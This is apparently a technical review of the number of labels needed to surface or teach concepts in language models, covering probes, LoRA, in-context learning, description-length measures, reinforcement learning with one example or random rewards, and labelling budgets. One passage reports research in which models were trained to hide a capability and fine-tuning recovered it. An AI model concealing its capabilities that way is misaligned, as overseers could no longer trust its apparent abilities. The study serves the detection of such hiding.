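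If the concept has k of 2 or more in the activations, both classes have the same mean, so the difference of means fails however many labels there are. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) uses a method that can handle such concepts. It fits a nonlinear predictor to the labels and finds the direction in which the predictor's output changes fastest, averaged over the training examples. It then gives that direction more weight in the inputs, refits the predictor and repeats. The final direction is the concept vector for that layer.

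Beaglehole and colleagues needed as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept. By adding concept vectors at every layer, they steered Llama 3.1 8B towards dishonesty, Shakespearean English, particular programming languages and other concepts, including some that earlier steering methods had failed on. *Science* published a later version of the work in 2026. The researchers conclude in UC San Diego's *A new method to steer AI output uncovers vulnerabilities and potential improvements* that models "know more than they express in responses".

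64 labels might be enough because the activations have a low effective dimension, or because the two sets of prompts are far apart. Each layer of that model has 4,096 activations. If these all varied equally, a difference of means from 64 clean labels would be right on only 53% of inputs, and reaching 86% would require an effective dimension of about 9. But if the means of the two sets are six standard deviations apart, 64 labels give 85% accuracy even with 4,096 equally variable activations (own calculation).

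Researchers often construct prompts that already fall into two classes. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) uses prompts with and without an added prefix, so its labels are correct by construction. The code reviewer has to judge existing snippets and is wrong on 30% of them. If those mistakes are random, it takes 400 of the reviewer's labels to match 64 correct ones.

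For detecting concepts, Beaglehole and colleagues used larger training sets. On a benchmark of hallucinated answers, with about 12,000 training examples, their best probe on Llama 3.1 8B was right 94% of the time. When asked directly, Llama was right 60% of the time and GPT-4o 65%. On a harder task with six categories and 550 training examples, the best probe reached 70%, compared with 40% for Llama and 46% for GPT-4o. The probes were trained on examples from each benchmark, so part of the gap may come from their learning what that benchmark counts as a hallucination.

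The type of probe hardly mattered when the training and test questions came from the same task. When the researchers applied directions from one task to a broader one, the best single-layer logistic probe reached 71% and the nonlinear method 82%. Combining layers raised this to about 85%.

### Low-rank fine-tuning

LoRA freezes a pre-trained weight matrix and adds a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices. The rank R is the number of directions the correction can use. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-1 correction has 8,192 trainable numbers, while full fine-tuning trains 16.8 million.

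Arunan J (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation*, derives an error that scales as

R·d/n

for n labels, up to a logarithm. For d = 4,096 and R = 1, bringing this ratio down to 0.1 takes about 41,000 labels (own calculation, ignoring constants). The result assumes that a correction of rank R or less is ideal, that the loss is bowl-shaped around it, and that training finds the best fit to the data. It therefore leaves out the search for the right direction.

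The lower bound also doesn't depend on what the model already represents. In its setting, the frozen weights contribute a known amount to each label. Subtracting that amount removes the weights from the problem, so the count is the same whether the correction surfaces a concept or teaches one. Pre-training can reduce this count only by making some corrections more likely than others, and a worst-case bound ignores how likely each correction is.

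In 168 fine-tuning runs on small language models, the validation loss first fell and then rose as the rank increased, as the paper predicts. But its lower bound for ranks above the ideal conflicts with another of its theorems, under which a suitable method incurs no penalty for extra rank. The formula is safest to use when R equals the ideal rank.

Dayi and Chen (2024), in *Gradient dynamics for low-rank fine-tuning beyond kernels*, do analyse the search. Their pre-trained model is a two-layer network with N neurons, and the ideal correction shifts every neuron's weights along one new direction, perpendicular to all existing features. The shift is comparable in size to the existing weights. When those weights are also perpendicular to one another, online gradient descent finds the new direction with about

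d·N⁴/ε⁴

labels, where ε is the allowed error in the squared overlap. The power of d is 1 for nearly any activation function, whatever its information exponent.

The correlation between a neuron's current output and its target explains why. In a model trained from scratch, this correlation contains m^k, which is flat at m = 0 when k is 2 or more. If the model has a pre-trained part that is already right, m^k becomes (q + s·m)^k, where q comes from the shared features and s from the new direction. Its slope at m = 0 is k·q^(k−1)·s, which isn't zero, so the saddle disappears (own derivation).

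Here the model does not represent the new direction at all, but its existing features reduce the number of labels needed to learn it, even when the direction has no overlap with them. However, the factor N⁴ seriously limits this benefit. At d = 1,000 and ignoring ε, the formula gives fewer than d² labels only when the network has five neurons or fewer (own calculation).

### When better pre-training lengthens the search

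Dayi and Chen fix the size of the correction in advance. In practice, LoRA has to learn both the size and the direction of the correction. *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning* (Nwemadji, Loureiro and Barbier, 2026) shows that having to learn both can make a better pre-trained model slower to fine-tune.

In their model, pre-training has produced a weight vector μw*, where the strength μ is between 0 and 1, so the vector points in the right direction but is too short. Fine-tuning adds a correction u·ω, where ω is a trainable unit vector and u is the correction's size. Together, u and the overlap m between ω and w* describe the state of training. As in standard LoRA, the correction starts close to zero and points in a random direction, so u and m both start at about 1/√d.

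For a linear link, the average loss is

½·[(1 − μ)² − 2(1 − μ)·u·m + u²].

Following its slope gives, while m is small,

rate of change of u = (1 − μ)·m − u
rate of change of m = (1 − μ)·u.

Each variable needs the other in order to grow, and both start near zero. LoRA has therefore created a saddle for a link with k = 1, which has none in ordinary training. The search takes about (τ/2)·ln d units of time, where one unit is 1/γ updates and

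τ = 2 / (√(1 + 4(1 − μ)²) − 1).

This gives a τ of 1.6 at μ = 0, 4.8 at μ = 0.5 and 101 at μ = 0.9 (own calculation). The value rises with μ because a better start leaves a smaller error, 1 − μ, and so a weaker gradient, while the term −u, which shrinks the correction, stays equally strong.

Full fine-tuning avoids this delay because it moves the whole vector directly and the error shrinks at the same rate for every μ. At d = 1,000 and μ = 0.9, it removes 90% of the remaining error in 2.3 units of time, while LoRA's search alone lasts about 350 (own calculation). Whether μ affects training speed also depends on the loss. Nwemadji and colleagues find that it has no effect when the link is linear and the loss rewards only the correlation between outputs and labels.

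The delay is less serious for a yes/no concept. Since μw* points exactly along w*, the output has the right sign before fine-tuning begins. The squared error at μ = 0.9 is also only 1% of its value at μ = 0. Nwemadji and colleagues report the same slowdown when the pre-trained vector also has a random component, but their simulations average each update over 5,000 fresh examples, so they measure training time more directly than the number of labels.

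For some links the search never ends. With z³ − 3z, the rate at which m grows is u multiplied by

18μ² − μ(45μ⁴ − 36μ² + 9)

I derived this expression myself, and it is equivalent to theirs. The first term is the pull towards w*. The second comes from the growth in the average squared output, the same effect that traps a neuron on spiked inputs. The two terms cancel at μ ≈ 0.32. Nwemadji and colleagues prove that every odd Hermite polynomial of degree 3 or more has at least one such value of μ. In their simulation at μ = 0.325, the overlap m was still about 0.04 after 250,000 training steps.

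Below 0.32, u and m grow, which the paper counts as escape, but with opposite signs, so the correction cancels the pre-trained component instead of completing it. Starting from μ = 0.2, small steps on the average loss would end with a model that always outputs zero (own calculation). The paper guarantees that training recovers w* after the search only under a convexity condition that this link doesn't meet.

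Squaring the labels at the start of training removes the deadlock. At μ = 0.325, training on squared labels left the search phase within 20,000 steps and brought m to about 0.5. Training then switched to the original labels and reached the solution after another long plateau.

This appears to happen because the squared label is the same for z and −z, while the model's output changes sign. The model can't fit such labels, so training can reduce the loss only by shrinking the output. It does this by cancelling μw*, which turns ω towards the axis of w*. Once the original labels return, u can grow back with the right sign. For a linear link, the same reasoning gives a τ of 1.9 at μ = 0.9, down from 101 (own calculation). It also explains the paper's finding that, with squared labels, stronger pre-training shortens the search for this link.

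If this is right, the direction comes entirely from the frozen weights, and the squared labels add no information about it. A developer could get the same benefit without labels by initializing ω along the pre-trained vector instead of at random.

Nwemadji and colleagues also tested small vision transformers, networks that classify images. They pre-trained each one on a source task, froze it at several checkpoints, and then trained LoRA corrections and an output layer on a second task. The table gives the accuracy after 100 passes over the fine-tuning data.

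| Source task and second task | Labels for second task | Pre-training passes | Source accuracy | Accuracy after LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten letters, then clothing | 5,000 | 2 | 87.5% | 79.0% |
| | | 5 | 91.1% | 80.2% |
| | | 100 | 93.3% | 77.5% |
| Everyday objects, then house numbers | 1,000 | 50 | 73.1% | 40.3% |
| | | 100 | 75.3% | 37.5% |
| | | 200 | 76.0% | 35.6% |

In a third experiment, which used 650 labels to move from clean letters to rotated and noisy ones, late checkpoints adapted even more slowly. These results fit the warning that source accuracy is a poor guide to how well a model will fine-tune. They are weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism, because in the theory the pre-trained model moves closer to the target, while a network that trains longer on letters may simply become less suited to clothing. The experiments also don't include full fine-tuning from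 the same checkpoints, which would show whether LoRA is responsible.

### Full fine-tuning

No comparable formula covers full fine-tuning, and counting trainable weights is a misleading way to estimate how many labels it needs. Setting R = d in the LoRA bound would give 16.8 million labels for one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, yet people fine-tune whole models on a few dozen examples.

Part of the explanation is that fine-tuning on so few examples barely moves the weights. The change in the output is then approximately the sum of each weight's change times the output's sensitivity to that weight. Fine-tuning becomes a linear probe whose features are these sensitivities, one per weight. They include the activations used by an ordinary probe, which are the output's sensitivities to the final layer's weights. The number of labels needed again depends on an effective dimension, which can be small even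 when the model has billions of weights.

Dayi and Chen note that this approximation works mainly with few examples. They cite experiments in which it failed to explain fine-tuning on certain language tasks, and others in which it failed because the prompt matched pre-training poorly. With more labels, the weights can move far enough to build new features. The number of labels needed then depends on the starting overlap and the exponent, as in the earlier sections. The same training run may both surface one concept and learn another.

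### Examples in the prompt

The labelled examples can also go in the prompt, followed by a new input for the model to classify. Oko, Song and colleagues (2024) study this with single-index tasks in *Pretrained transformer efficiently learns low-dimensional target functions in-context*. They pre-train a small transformer on many tasks, each with its own direction and link function, and all the directions lie in the same s-dimensional subspace. They then keep the weights fixed, and the model has to infer each new task from its prompt.

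They prove that the number of examples in the prompt needs to grow only as a power of s, with an exponent proportional to the degree of the link, and does not depend on the full dimension d. Any method that uses only the prompt needs at least order d examples. The model instead finds the subspace during pre-training, which requires a number of tasks that grows as a power of d, where the power depends on the information exponent.

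The degree matters because the transformer in effect fits a general polynomial inside the subspace. A polynomial of degree 3 has 165 coefficients in 8 variables and 6,545 in 32 (own calculation). Oko and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with s = 8 and found that it needed almost the same number of examples at d = 16 and d = 32. It also needed fewer examples than a kernel method or a neural network that learned from the prompt's examples alone.

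*Nonlinear transformers can perform inference-time feature learning* (Nishikawa, Song and colleagues, 2025) improves the result by replacing the degree with the generative exponent. The transformer's attention layer finds the direction itself instead of fitting a general polynomial. It can do this because its softmax function weights each example by an exponential of its label, which has the same effect as transforming the labels before training. In the paper's experiment with the link z³ − 3z, the number of examples a six-layer GPT-2 needed grew roughly as d^1.15, more slowly than the d^1.5 limit for methods that use only correlations. As with any label transformation, the advantage disappears for yes/no labels.

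Other work varies how the model uses the prompt. *Mamba Can Learn Low-Dimensional Targets In-Context via Test-Time Feature Learning* (2025) extends the question to Mamba, an architecture designed to process long sequences with less computation than transformers. *Test time training enhances in-context learning of nonlinear functions* (2025) combines prompting with fine-tuning by retraining one layer on the prompt's examples before the model answers. The number of examples again depends on s and the generative exponent but not on d, and the prediction error falls roughly as √(s^1.5/n) for n examples.

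*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026), the newest of these analyses, shows how much the count depends on the architecture. It compares two one-layer transformers that differ in where they apply a nonlinear function. The first applies a fixed function to the inputs before attention, and needs about d^j examples to recover the degree-j part of the link. The second applies attention to the original inputs and a learned function afterwards, and recovers the whole link with about d examples. At d = 1,000, ignoring constants, the first needs a billion examples to recover the cubic part, while the second needs a thousand. The links must have k = 1, which gives the second transformer a linear signal to learn from.

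This second transformer is also closely related to probes. Its attention layer averages label times input over the prompt, multiplies the average by a learned matrix, and compares the result with the new input. If the matrix leaves the average unchanged, the layer is using a difference of class means computed from the prompt. If pre-training has turned the matrix into a projection onto s dimensions, it removes the noise from all other dimensions. For a yes/no threshold, the prompt then needs as many examples as a probe in a known subspace. For s = 10, that is about 70 examples with clean labels or 440 with the reviewer's labels (own calculation).

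Gu and colleagues draw their directions from the whole space, so their transformer has no small subspace to use. They vary the number of tasks used in pre-training. When that number is small and pre-training is long enough, the transformer with the fixed function can do better on those tasks, presumably because the prompt is then needed only to identify a familiar task.

All of these transformers were trained on prompts with the same form as the test prompts, while language models are trained mostly on ordinary text. The theorems show how a prompt can use a small family of concepts, but not how large that family is for security or any other concept in a real model.

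### The four methods compared

The methods also differ in what can make them fail, which matters because extra labels don't always help.

| Method | What sets the number of labels | A case where more labels don't help |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The effective dimension after regularisation | The two classes have the same mean and differ only in their spread |
| LoRA | Rank times dimension for accuracy, and the size of the remaining error for the length of the search | The pulls on the correction cancel, as at μ ≈ 0.32 for z³ − 3z |
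| Full fine-tuning | The effective dimension if the weights barely move, otherwise the starting overlap and the exponent | The weak labels follow a rival concept that training can fit |
| Examples in the prompt | The dimension of the concept family learned in pre-training | The concept lies outside that family |

The number of labels it takes to surface a concept a model already represents depends on which weights or activations the method uses, where it starts and which loss it minimises.

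## How to tell surfacing from learning in a language model

To decide how many labels to buy, a developer first has to know whether the model already represents the concept. The model's score before training doesn't settle this. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took two saved versions of an OLMo model that each solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic word problems. They then gave both versions the same further training, rewarding every correct answer. One version reached 8.5% in its best run, and the other reached 55%.

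A linear probe gives some evidence that a model already represents a concept, and in the Pythia and OLMo tests, probe accuracy usually tracked success with weak labels. But a probe also trains on labels, so it may have learned the task itself. Another approach is to measure how much information the labels had to supply before the model improved.

### Excess description length

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define such a measure, which needs only the training log and a test set. On the first pass through the data, the model predicts each label before training on it. Its loss on that label, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the right answer. A yes/no label costs 1 bit if the model gave it 50%, and 0.15 bits if it gave it 90%. Excess description length, or EDL, adds up how much worse these predictions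 were than those of the finished model:

EDL = sum over the training examples of (loss before training on the example − final test loss)

Suppose two models both start at chance and train on the same 500 labels. The table gives each model's average loss per label (own example).

| Labels | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 101–200 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 201–300 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
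| 301–400 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 401–500 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Final test loss | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **EDL** | **10 bits** | **230 bits** |

Models A and B look the same before and after training, but B took in 23 times as much information during training. A could already predict most of its labels.

The name comes from data compression. Suppose Alice has the labels, Bob has only the inputs, and both have identical copies of the untrained model. Alice sends the labels one at a time, using the model's predictions to compress them, and both train their copies on each label as it arrives. For model B, sending all 500 labels takes 330 bits. Sending another 500 with the trained model would take only 100 bits, so 230 bits of the original message went into improving the model's predictions.

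Weak labels make these quantities harder to measure. If the reviewer is right 70% of the time and makes random mistakes, even a model that knows the concept perfectly has a loss of 0.88 bits on the reviewer's next label. Each label can therefore add at most 0.12 bits to EDL. Since training needs 6.25 times as many of these labels, the total is about three quarters of what it would be with clean ones. But the random mistakes make the losses vary, which over 1,000 labels shifts EDL by about 18 bits in either direction (own calculation), so a true EDL of 10 bits would be too small to detect in a single run.

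### What EDL measures in simple cases

Donoway and colleagues first consider an artificial case in which coin flips decide the labels. Encoding each yes/no label takes 1 bit during training, and encoding a new one still takes 1 bit afterwards, so EDL is zero. The model may memorise the training labels, but that doesn't help it predict others. (If memorising makes it overconfident on new inputs, EDL becomes negative.) A low EDL is therefore interesting only if the model has also improved.

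In the second case, suppose the model assigns equal probability to 16,384 rules, each of which predicts a different answer to some question. A single example with the right answer then identifies the rule. The model gave that answer a probability of 1 in 16,384, so encoding it takes 14 bits, and the example adds 14 bits to EDL.

With yes/no labels, one example usually gives much less information about the rule. If half of the rules predict "yes", the label takes 1 bit to encode and leaves 8,192 rules. A "yes" that only one rule predicts would identify the rule, but such a label is expected only once in 16,384 times. Donoway and colleagues write that the information a label carries about the rule can exceed the label's own entropy. On average this is impossible, because the mutual information between two variables never exceeds the entropy of either. In their formal result, one example adds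 log k bits to EDL but gives log m bits of information about the rule, where k is the number of possible labels and m the number of rules. However, the result assumes both that exactly one rule fits the observed label and that m/k rules fit every label, which means that k equals m.

One example can surface a concept, then, if its answer is long and informative or if the model was choosing among very few candidates.

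EDL can miss something new when it applies only to rare inputs. Suppose 1% of code snippets manage memory by hand, and the model learns a rule that saves 1 bit on each of them. The average saving is 0.01 bits per snippet, so over 1,000 examples the rule can add at most about 10 bits to EDL, even if it is entirely new to the model.

Learning the answer format can inflate EDL. A model that has to write "The answer is" before each answer will assign those words a low probability at first, then learn them almost immediately. This produces a burst of EDL unrelated to the capability being studied. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer.

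The case closest to learning from scratch is a task made of K separate concepts, each of which the model masters after one example. The first few examples are surprising, but they hardly help on the test set because most of the concepts are still missing. As coverage grows, each example contributes more, until new examples begin to repeat old ones. If knowing a concept saves Δ bits, then with n examples and u = n/K,

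EDL ≈ K·Δ·[1 − (1 + u)·exp(−u)].

EDL per example peaks at about 1.79 × K examples. The same formula applies to any learner whose excess loss shrinks by a fraction 1/K with each label, so K can also represent how slowly the model learns. The table gives EDL per example for Δ = 1 bit (own calculation).

| Examples | K = 5 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.10 |

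The fast learner's EDL per example falls from the smallest dataset onward, while the slow learner's rises before it falls. Donoway and colleagues treat a fall from the start as a sign of eliciting and an initial rise as a sign of teaching.

### The signatures in real models

They also preview results from companion experiments on Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. On arithmetic and reasoning tasks, the curves had the predicted shapes. When the researchers shuffled the labels, EDL fell to nearly zero.

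In the most useful experiment, the researchers first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written with the usual operator, and then measured EDL on a task that needed the skill. The task's signature switched from teaching to eliciting, and the amount of information involved fell by a factor of 10 to 100. This is better evidence than a comparison between different tasks because the target task stayed the same.

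*Bits That Count* (ICML 2026) extends the tests to reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following. It reports that eliciting takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to reach a large fraction of the model's best performance. Three bits can only distinguish between eight options, so in these cases the models must have been close to the right behaviour already.

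In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide a capability, so the researchers knew it was there. They found that fine-tuning was the most reliable way to recover it.

EDL also helps predict when LoRA will do worse than full fine-tuning. Donoway and colleagues report that LoRA falls behind above roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter when eliciting, and above about 1 bit per parameter when teaching. For the earlier rank-1 correction, which has 8,192 trainable parameters, the limits would be about 80 to 800 bits for eliciting and 8,000 bits for teaching (own calculation). If these limits depended only on how much an adapter can store, they should be the same in both cases. Donoway and colleagues leave the reason for the difference open.

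### How few parameters are enough

If a model already has a capability, a very small change to its weights should bring it out. In an earlier paper, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), Donoway and others tested this by training only a few randomly chosen parameters and freezing the rest. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it. As the number of trained parameters increased, the share of the gap recovered fit a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. The pattern held for several model families and sizes, including reasoning models.

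At 16 bits each, 100 parameters can hold at most 1,600 bits. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train only 13 parameters, or 208 bits, and brought a Qwen2.5 model to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) compares such results by the length of the shortest program that makes a given model reach a given score. The program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a set of adapter weights. Before adaptation, none of the three pre-trained models tested solved more than 30% of GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. Reaching 78.4% took roughly 1.2 million bits, over 200 times as many. The gain to 72.2% looks like surfacing, while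 the last six points could include learning.

They also compared different stages of training. The best score they could get from Olmo3-7B was 1.1% when it was randomly initialised and 67.6% after pre-training. Reaching the higher score took a program of about 5 million bits. After the developers' own post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits scored almost no better than programs of that length. Some of this drop in the length needed may be because the post-training data included GSM8K's training problems. All of the lengths are upper limits, since nobody can rule out a shorter program.

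A short program may still take many labels to find. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the length of the finished program but not the data used to find it. For a yes/no concept, the earlier formula for picking from a list relates program length to the number of labels needed. There are 2²⁰⁸ possible settings of 26 bytes. If one of them matches the concept, about 1,200 clean labels, or about 7,400 from the reviewer, are enough to rule out every setting that does no better than chance (own calculation). These figures apply to a learner that can search all the settings, and gradient descent may need more labels.

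### Training on a single example

Reinforcement learning provides the most extreme results. In the usual method for mathematics, the model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this with a single repeated problem. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, which matched its score after training on 1,209 problems.

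One successful example asks for the wind speed that puts a certain pressure on a sail. The model could already do almost all of this problem before training, when 57.8% of its sampled answers were 12.7, which is correct to one decimal place, although the dataset gives 12.8. It learned to answer the problem within 100 training steps, yet its test score kept rising for more than a thousand steps.

Wang and colleagues varied the label to see how much it mattered. The table gives the best MATH-500 score for each version.

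| Reward during training | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 36.0% |
| For the dataset's answer, 12.8 | 74.8% |
| For the more accurate answer, 12.7 | 73.4% |
| For a plausible wrong answer, 4 | 57.0% |
| For an absurd answer, 929,725 | 64.4% |
| None, with the other training terms unchanged | 65.4% |

The last version still included a term that encourages varied output. About three quarters of the improvement came without any reward (own calculation), so the label can't have supplied most of it. Wang and colleagues attribute a large part of the improvement to better formatting, both with one example and with the full dataset, though they find that the sail problem led to some improvement beyond formatting.

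Training on one label also took a lot of computing. The run sampled 1,024 answers per step, for a total of almost two million attempts at the same problem. The researchers also chose the example by first training on all 1,209 labelled problems and ranking them, although most of the other problems they tried raised the score by about 30 points or more. The gain was much smaller for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which went from 40.8% to 45.8% with one example. A lack of labels doesn't explain this, since training on the full dataset brought it only to 43.2%.

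### Random rewards

Even rewards that contain no information can raise a model's score. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty rewards, summarises an experiment by Shao and colleagues in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on problems from AIME 2025, a more recent competition.

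It is surprising that random rewards have any effect. Each update raises the probability of the rewarded answers and lowers that of the others, but the rewards ignore the answers' content, so these changes cancel on average (own derivation). Shao and colleagues suggested that the remaining effect comes from clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can change an answer's probability. Clipping could favour whatever the model already tends to do, which for Qwen includes reasoning in the style of computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this and attributes the gains to the model's strength, because a model that is usually right has fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce.

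Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found another explanation, which is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had probably seen the test problems in training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Neither model could complete any problem this way on a newer benchmark. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that Qwen could not have seen. Training with correct rewards steadily improved its score on these, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain.

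*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports a similar contrast after training with incorrect rewards. Qwen3-8B improved substantially, but Llama and OLMo models did not and showed no sign of recalling the test problems.

Models also represent answers they have memorised, so random rewards may still have surfaced Qwen's ability to recall these answers rather than its ability to solve the problems. Either ability produces correct answers on MATH-500, but recall doesn't help on new problems. Some of the gain may instead come from the prompt format. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models score far better without the standard chat format, so training that merely undoes the format's effect looks like an improvement in mathematics.

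Contamination doesn't explain everything. Mao and colleagues tested saved versions of OLMo-2-7B on newly generated word problems and found that the effect of training with rewards depended on how far pre-training had progressed. After 34 billion tokens of text, neither correct nor random rewards raised the score by more than half a point on average. After 3,896 billion, correct rewards raised it by an average of 79.5 points from 2.5%, and random rewards by 4.3. The developers then switched to a more curated mixture of text. After 5 billion tokens of this mixture, random rewards raised the score by an average of 26.8 points from 13.5%.

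The runs behind that average differed widely. Four of the eight ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the others gained much less. Across twelve versions from this later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and exceeded 10 points for only three. Taken together, these results resemble the instability that Wu and colleagues saw more than the best runs do.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained two versions of OLMo on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. One version came from the end of the main pre-training and the other from just after the switch. When the earlier version had written the answers, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. When the later version had written them, the earlier one gained 2.9 and the later one 13.7. The later version gained more from the same answers, so answer quality can't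 be the whole explanation.

The prompt also mattered. When the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, one run rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. With random tokens alone, no run got above 23%.

Mao and colleagues prove that independent random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, and they propose the method as a probe that can't learn the task from its labels. Picking the best run afterwards does use such information, but choosing one run out of eight takes at most 3 bits (own calculation). In their experiment, the chosen run reached 77.5%, while several others barely improved. So a small amount of information can sometimes produce a large gain in a model that is ready for it. However, the model may only have found a more reliable way of producing answers, a possibility that Mao and colleagues leave open.

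### Does a low EDL show that the model represented the concept?

A low EDL does not by itself show that training surfaced a concept the model already represented. EDL may also be low because a new rule applies to few inputs, because the model's predictions were already good, or because training stopped before anything improved. These explanations are less likely if the score rose a lot on a balanced test set. Even then, the model may have learned a new rule that was easy to learn, for example one that depended on only a few features of the raw input.

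A high EDL doesn't prove that the concept was missing either. If the concept lies along one of 1,000 equally variable activations and the developer doesn't know which one, a linear classifier needs thousands of labels. Its test loss at first falls almost linearly, so EDL per example rises, which is the signature of teaching (own derivation). Learning a simple threshold on 1,000 raw input features would produce the same curve. The signature also depends on which dataset sizes the researcher tries. With K = 100, someone who started at 1,000 examples would only see EDL per example fall and might conclude that training had elicited the capability.

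EDL also depends on the training method, as Donoway and colleagues stress. For the parity of three features out of 1,000, naming the features takes only 27 bits, but plain online gradient descent needs about a million labels to find them. Each label takes about 1 bit to encode until the search succeeds, so EDL would be around a million bits (own calculation, ignoring constants). In the same way, a poor choice of optimiser could make surfacing look like learning.

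EDL is therefore most informative when a comparison holds the method, labels and dataset sizes fixed and changes only what the model had learned beforehand, as in the multiplication experiment. Donoway and colleagues developed EDL for supervised fine-tuning, and applying it to the reinforcement-learning results would require further work.

EDL doesn't distinguish the right concept from an easy rival, because both may already be in the model. The labels from the reviewer described earlier match security 70% of the time and tidiness 85% of the time. If training finds either concept after about ten labels, EDL is about 1 bit for security and 4 bits for tidiness. Both values are tiny, and the final test loss on the reviewer's own labels is lower for tidiness, at 0.61 bits compared with 0.88. On correct test labels, the loss is lower for security, at 0.51 bits compared with 0.86 (own calculation,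 assuming that each model's confidence matches its accuracy on the reviewer's labels).

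## How to spend a labelling budget

A developer with a fixed budget can buy a few labels from an expert or many more from a cheaper labeller who is sometimes wrong. If the cheaper labeller's mistakes are random, the developer can use a short formula to choose between them. If the mistakes follow a pattern, the choice also depends on the size of the budget, and the developer needs some correct labels whatever the prices.

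### The break-even price

Random flips at rate η multiply the number of labels needed by 1/(1 − 2η)². Suppose weak labels cost c each and correct ones cost C. A job that takes n correct labels then costs nC with correct labels and nc/(1 − 2η)² with weak ones, so the weak labels are the better buy if

c/C < (1 − 2η)².

A noisy label saves money only if its price, as a fraction of an expert label's, is below 0.16 at a flip rate of 30%, or below 0.04 at 40%. If a security expert charges $10 a snippet, work that takes 1,000 expert labels costs $10,000. A reviewer who charges $1 a snippet and is right 70% of the time could do the same work for $6,250, but one who is right only 60% of the time would have to label 25,000 snippets, for $25,000. The break-even flip rate is 34% for labels at a tenth of the expert's price and 45% for labels at a hundredth (own calculation).

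Because n cancels, the rule gives the same answer for surfacing a concept as for learning it. The rule is less accurate when very few labels are needed. For example, picking an exact match from the list of 16,384 candidates took 19 clean labels or 298 of the reviewer's. At $1 per clean label and $0.10 per reviewer label, the clean labels cost $19 and the reviewer's cost $29.80, although under the rule the reviewer's labels are the better buy.

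Labels from small AI models roughly break even with human labels when they cost a tenth as much. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), models with 0.5 billion parameters agreed with human annotators 62.5% of the time on average, and models with 7 billion agreed 65.7% of the time. If the human choices are right and the models' mistakes are random, a label from the smaller model is worth a sixteenth of a correct label, and one from the larger model is worth about a tenth. The larger model is therefore better value only if its labels cost less than 1.6 times as much as the smaller model's (own calculation).

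By the same arithmetic, labelling new snippets is more useful than labelling the same snippet again. If three independent reviewers are each right 70% of the time, their majority verdict is right 78% of the time, which is worth 0.32 correct labels. Three labels on three different snippets are worth 0.48 (own calculation). Asking one AI model three times about the same snippet should help even less than asking three reviewers, because its mistakes tend to repeat. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) models such repeated judgements as correlated.

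### When the mistakes follow a pattern

Somerstep and colleagues found that when weak labels contain a systematic error, the student's error stops falling at some level b, however many weak labels the developer buys. The flip rate doesn't measure b, so the break-even rule can recommend weak labels even when they will stop helping long before the money runs out.

A simple model shows how the advice changes. Let a student trained on n correct labels have a squared error of V/n, and one trained on n weak labels have b + V/((1 − 2η)²n), where η now covers only the random mistakes. Assume the developer can average the two students with ideal weights and that their errors are unrelated. Define N₀ = V/b, the number of correct labels that would bring the error down to b on their own. If a correct label costs $1, the best amount to spend on weak labels is

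N₀·(√q − q) dollars, where q = (c/C)/(1 − 2η)²,

and everything beyond that should go on correct ones (own derivation). When q is 1 or more, the developer should buy no weak labels, which is the break-even rule again. As b approaches zero, N₀ grows without limit and the whole budget goes on weak labels.

If weak labels cost a tenth as much as correct ones and 30% of them are flipped at random, the formula gives a weak-label budget of 0.17·N₀. When N₀ is 600, the developer should spend the first $100 on weak labels and the rest on correct ones, so weak labels take up all of a $100 budget, a third of $300 and 1% of $10,000. The amount to spend on weak labels never exceeds a quarter of N₀, whatever their price.

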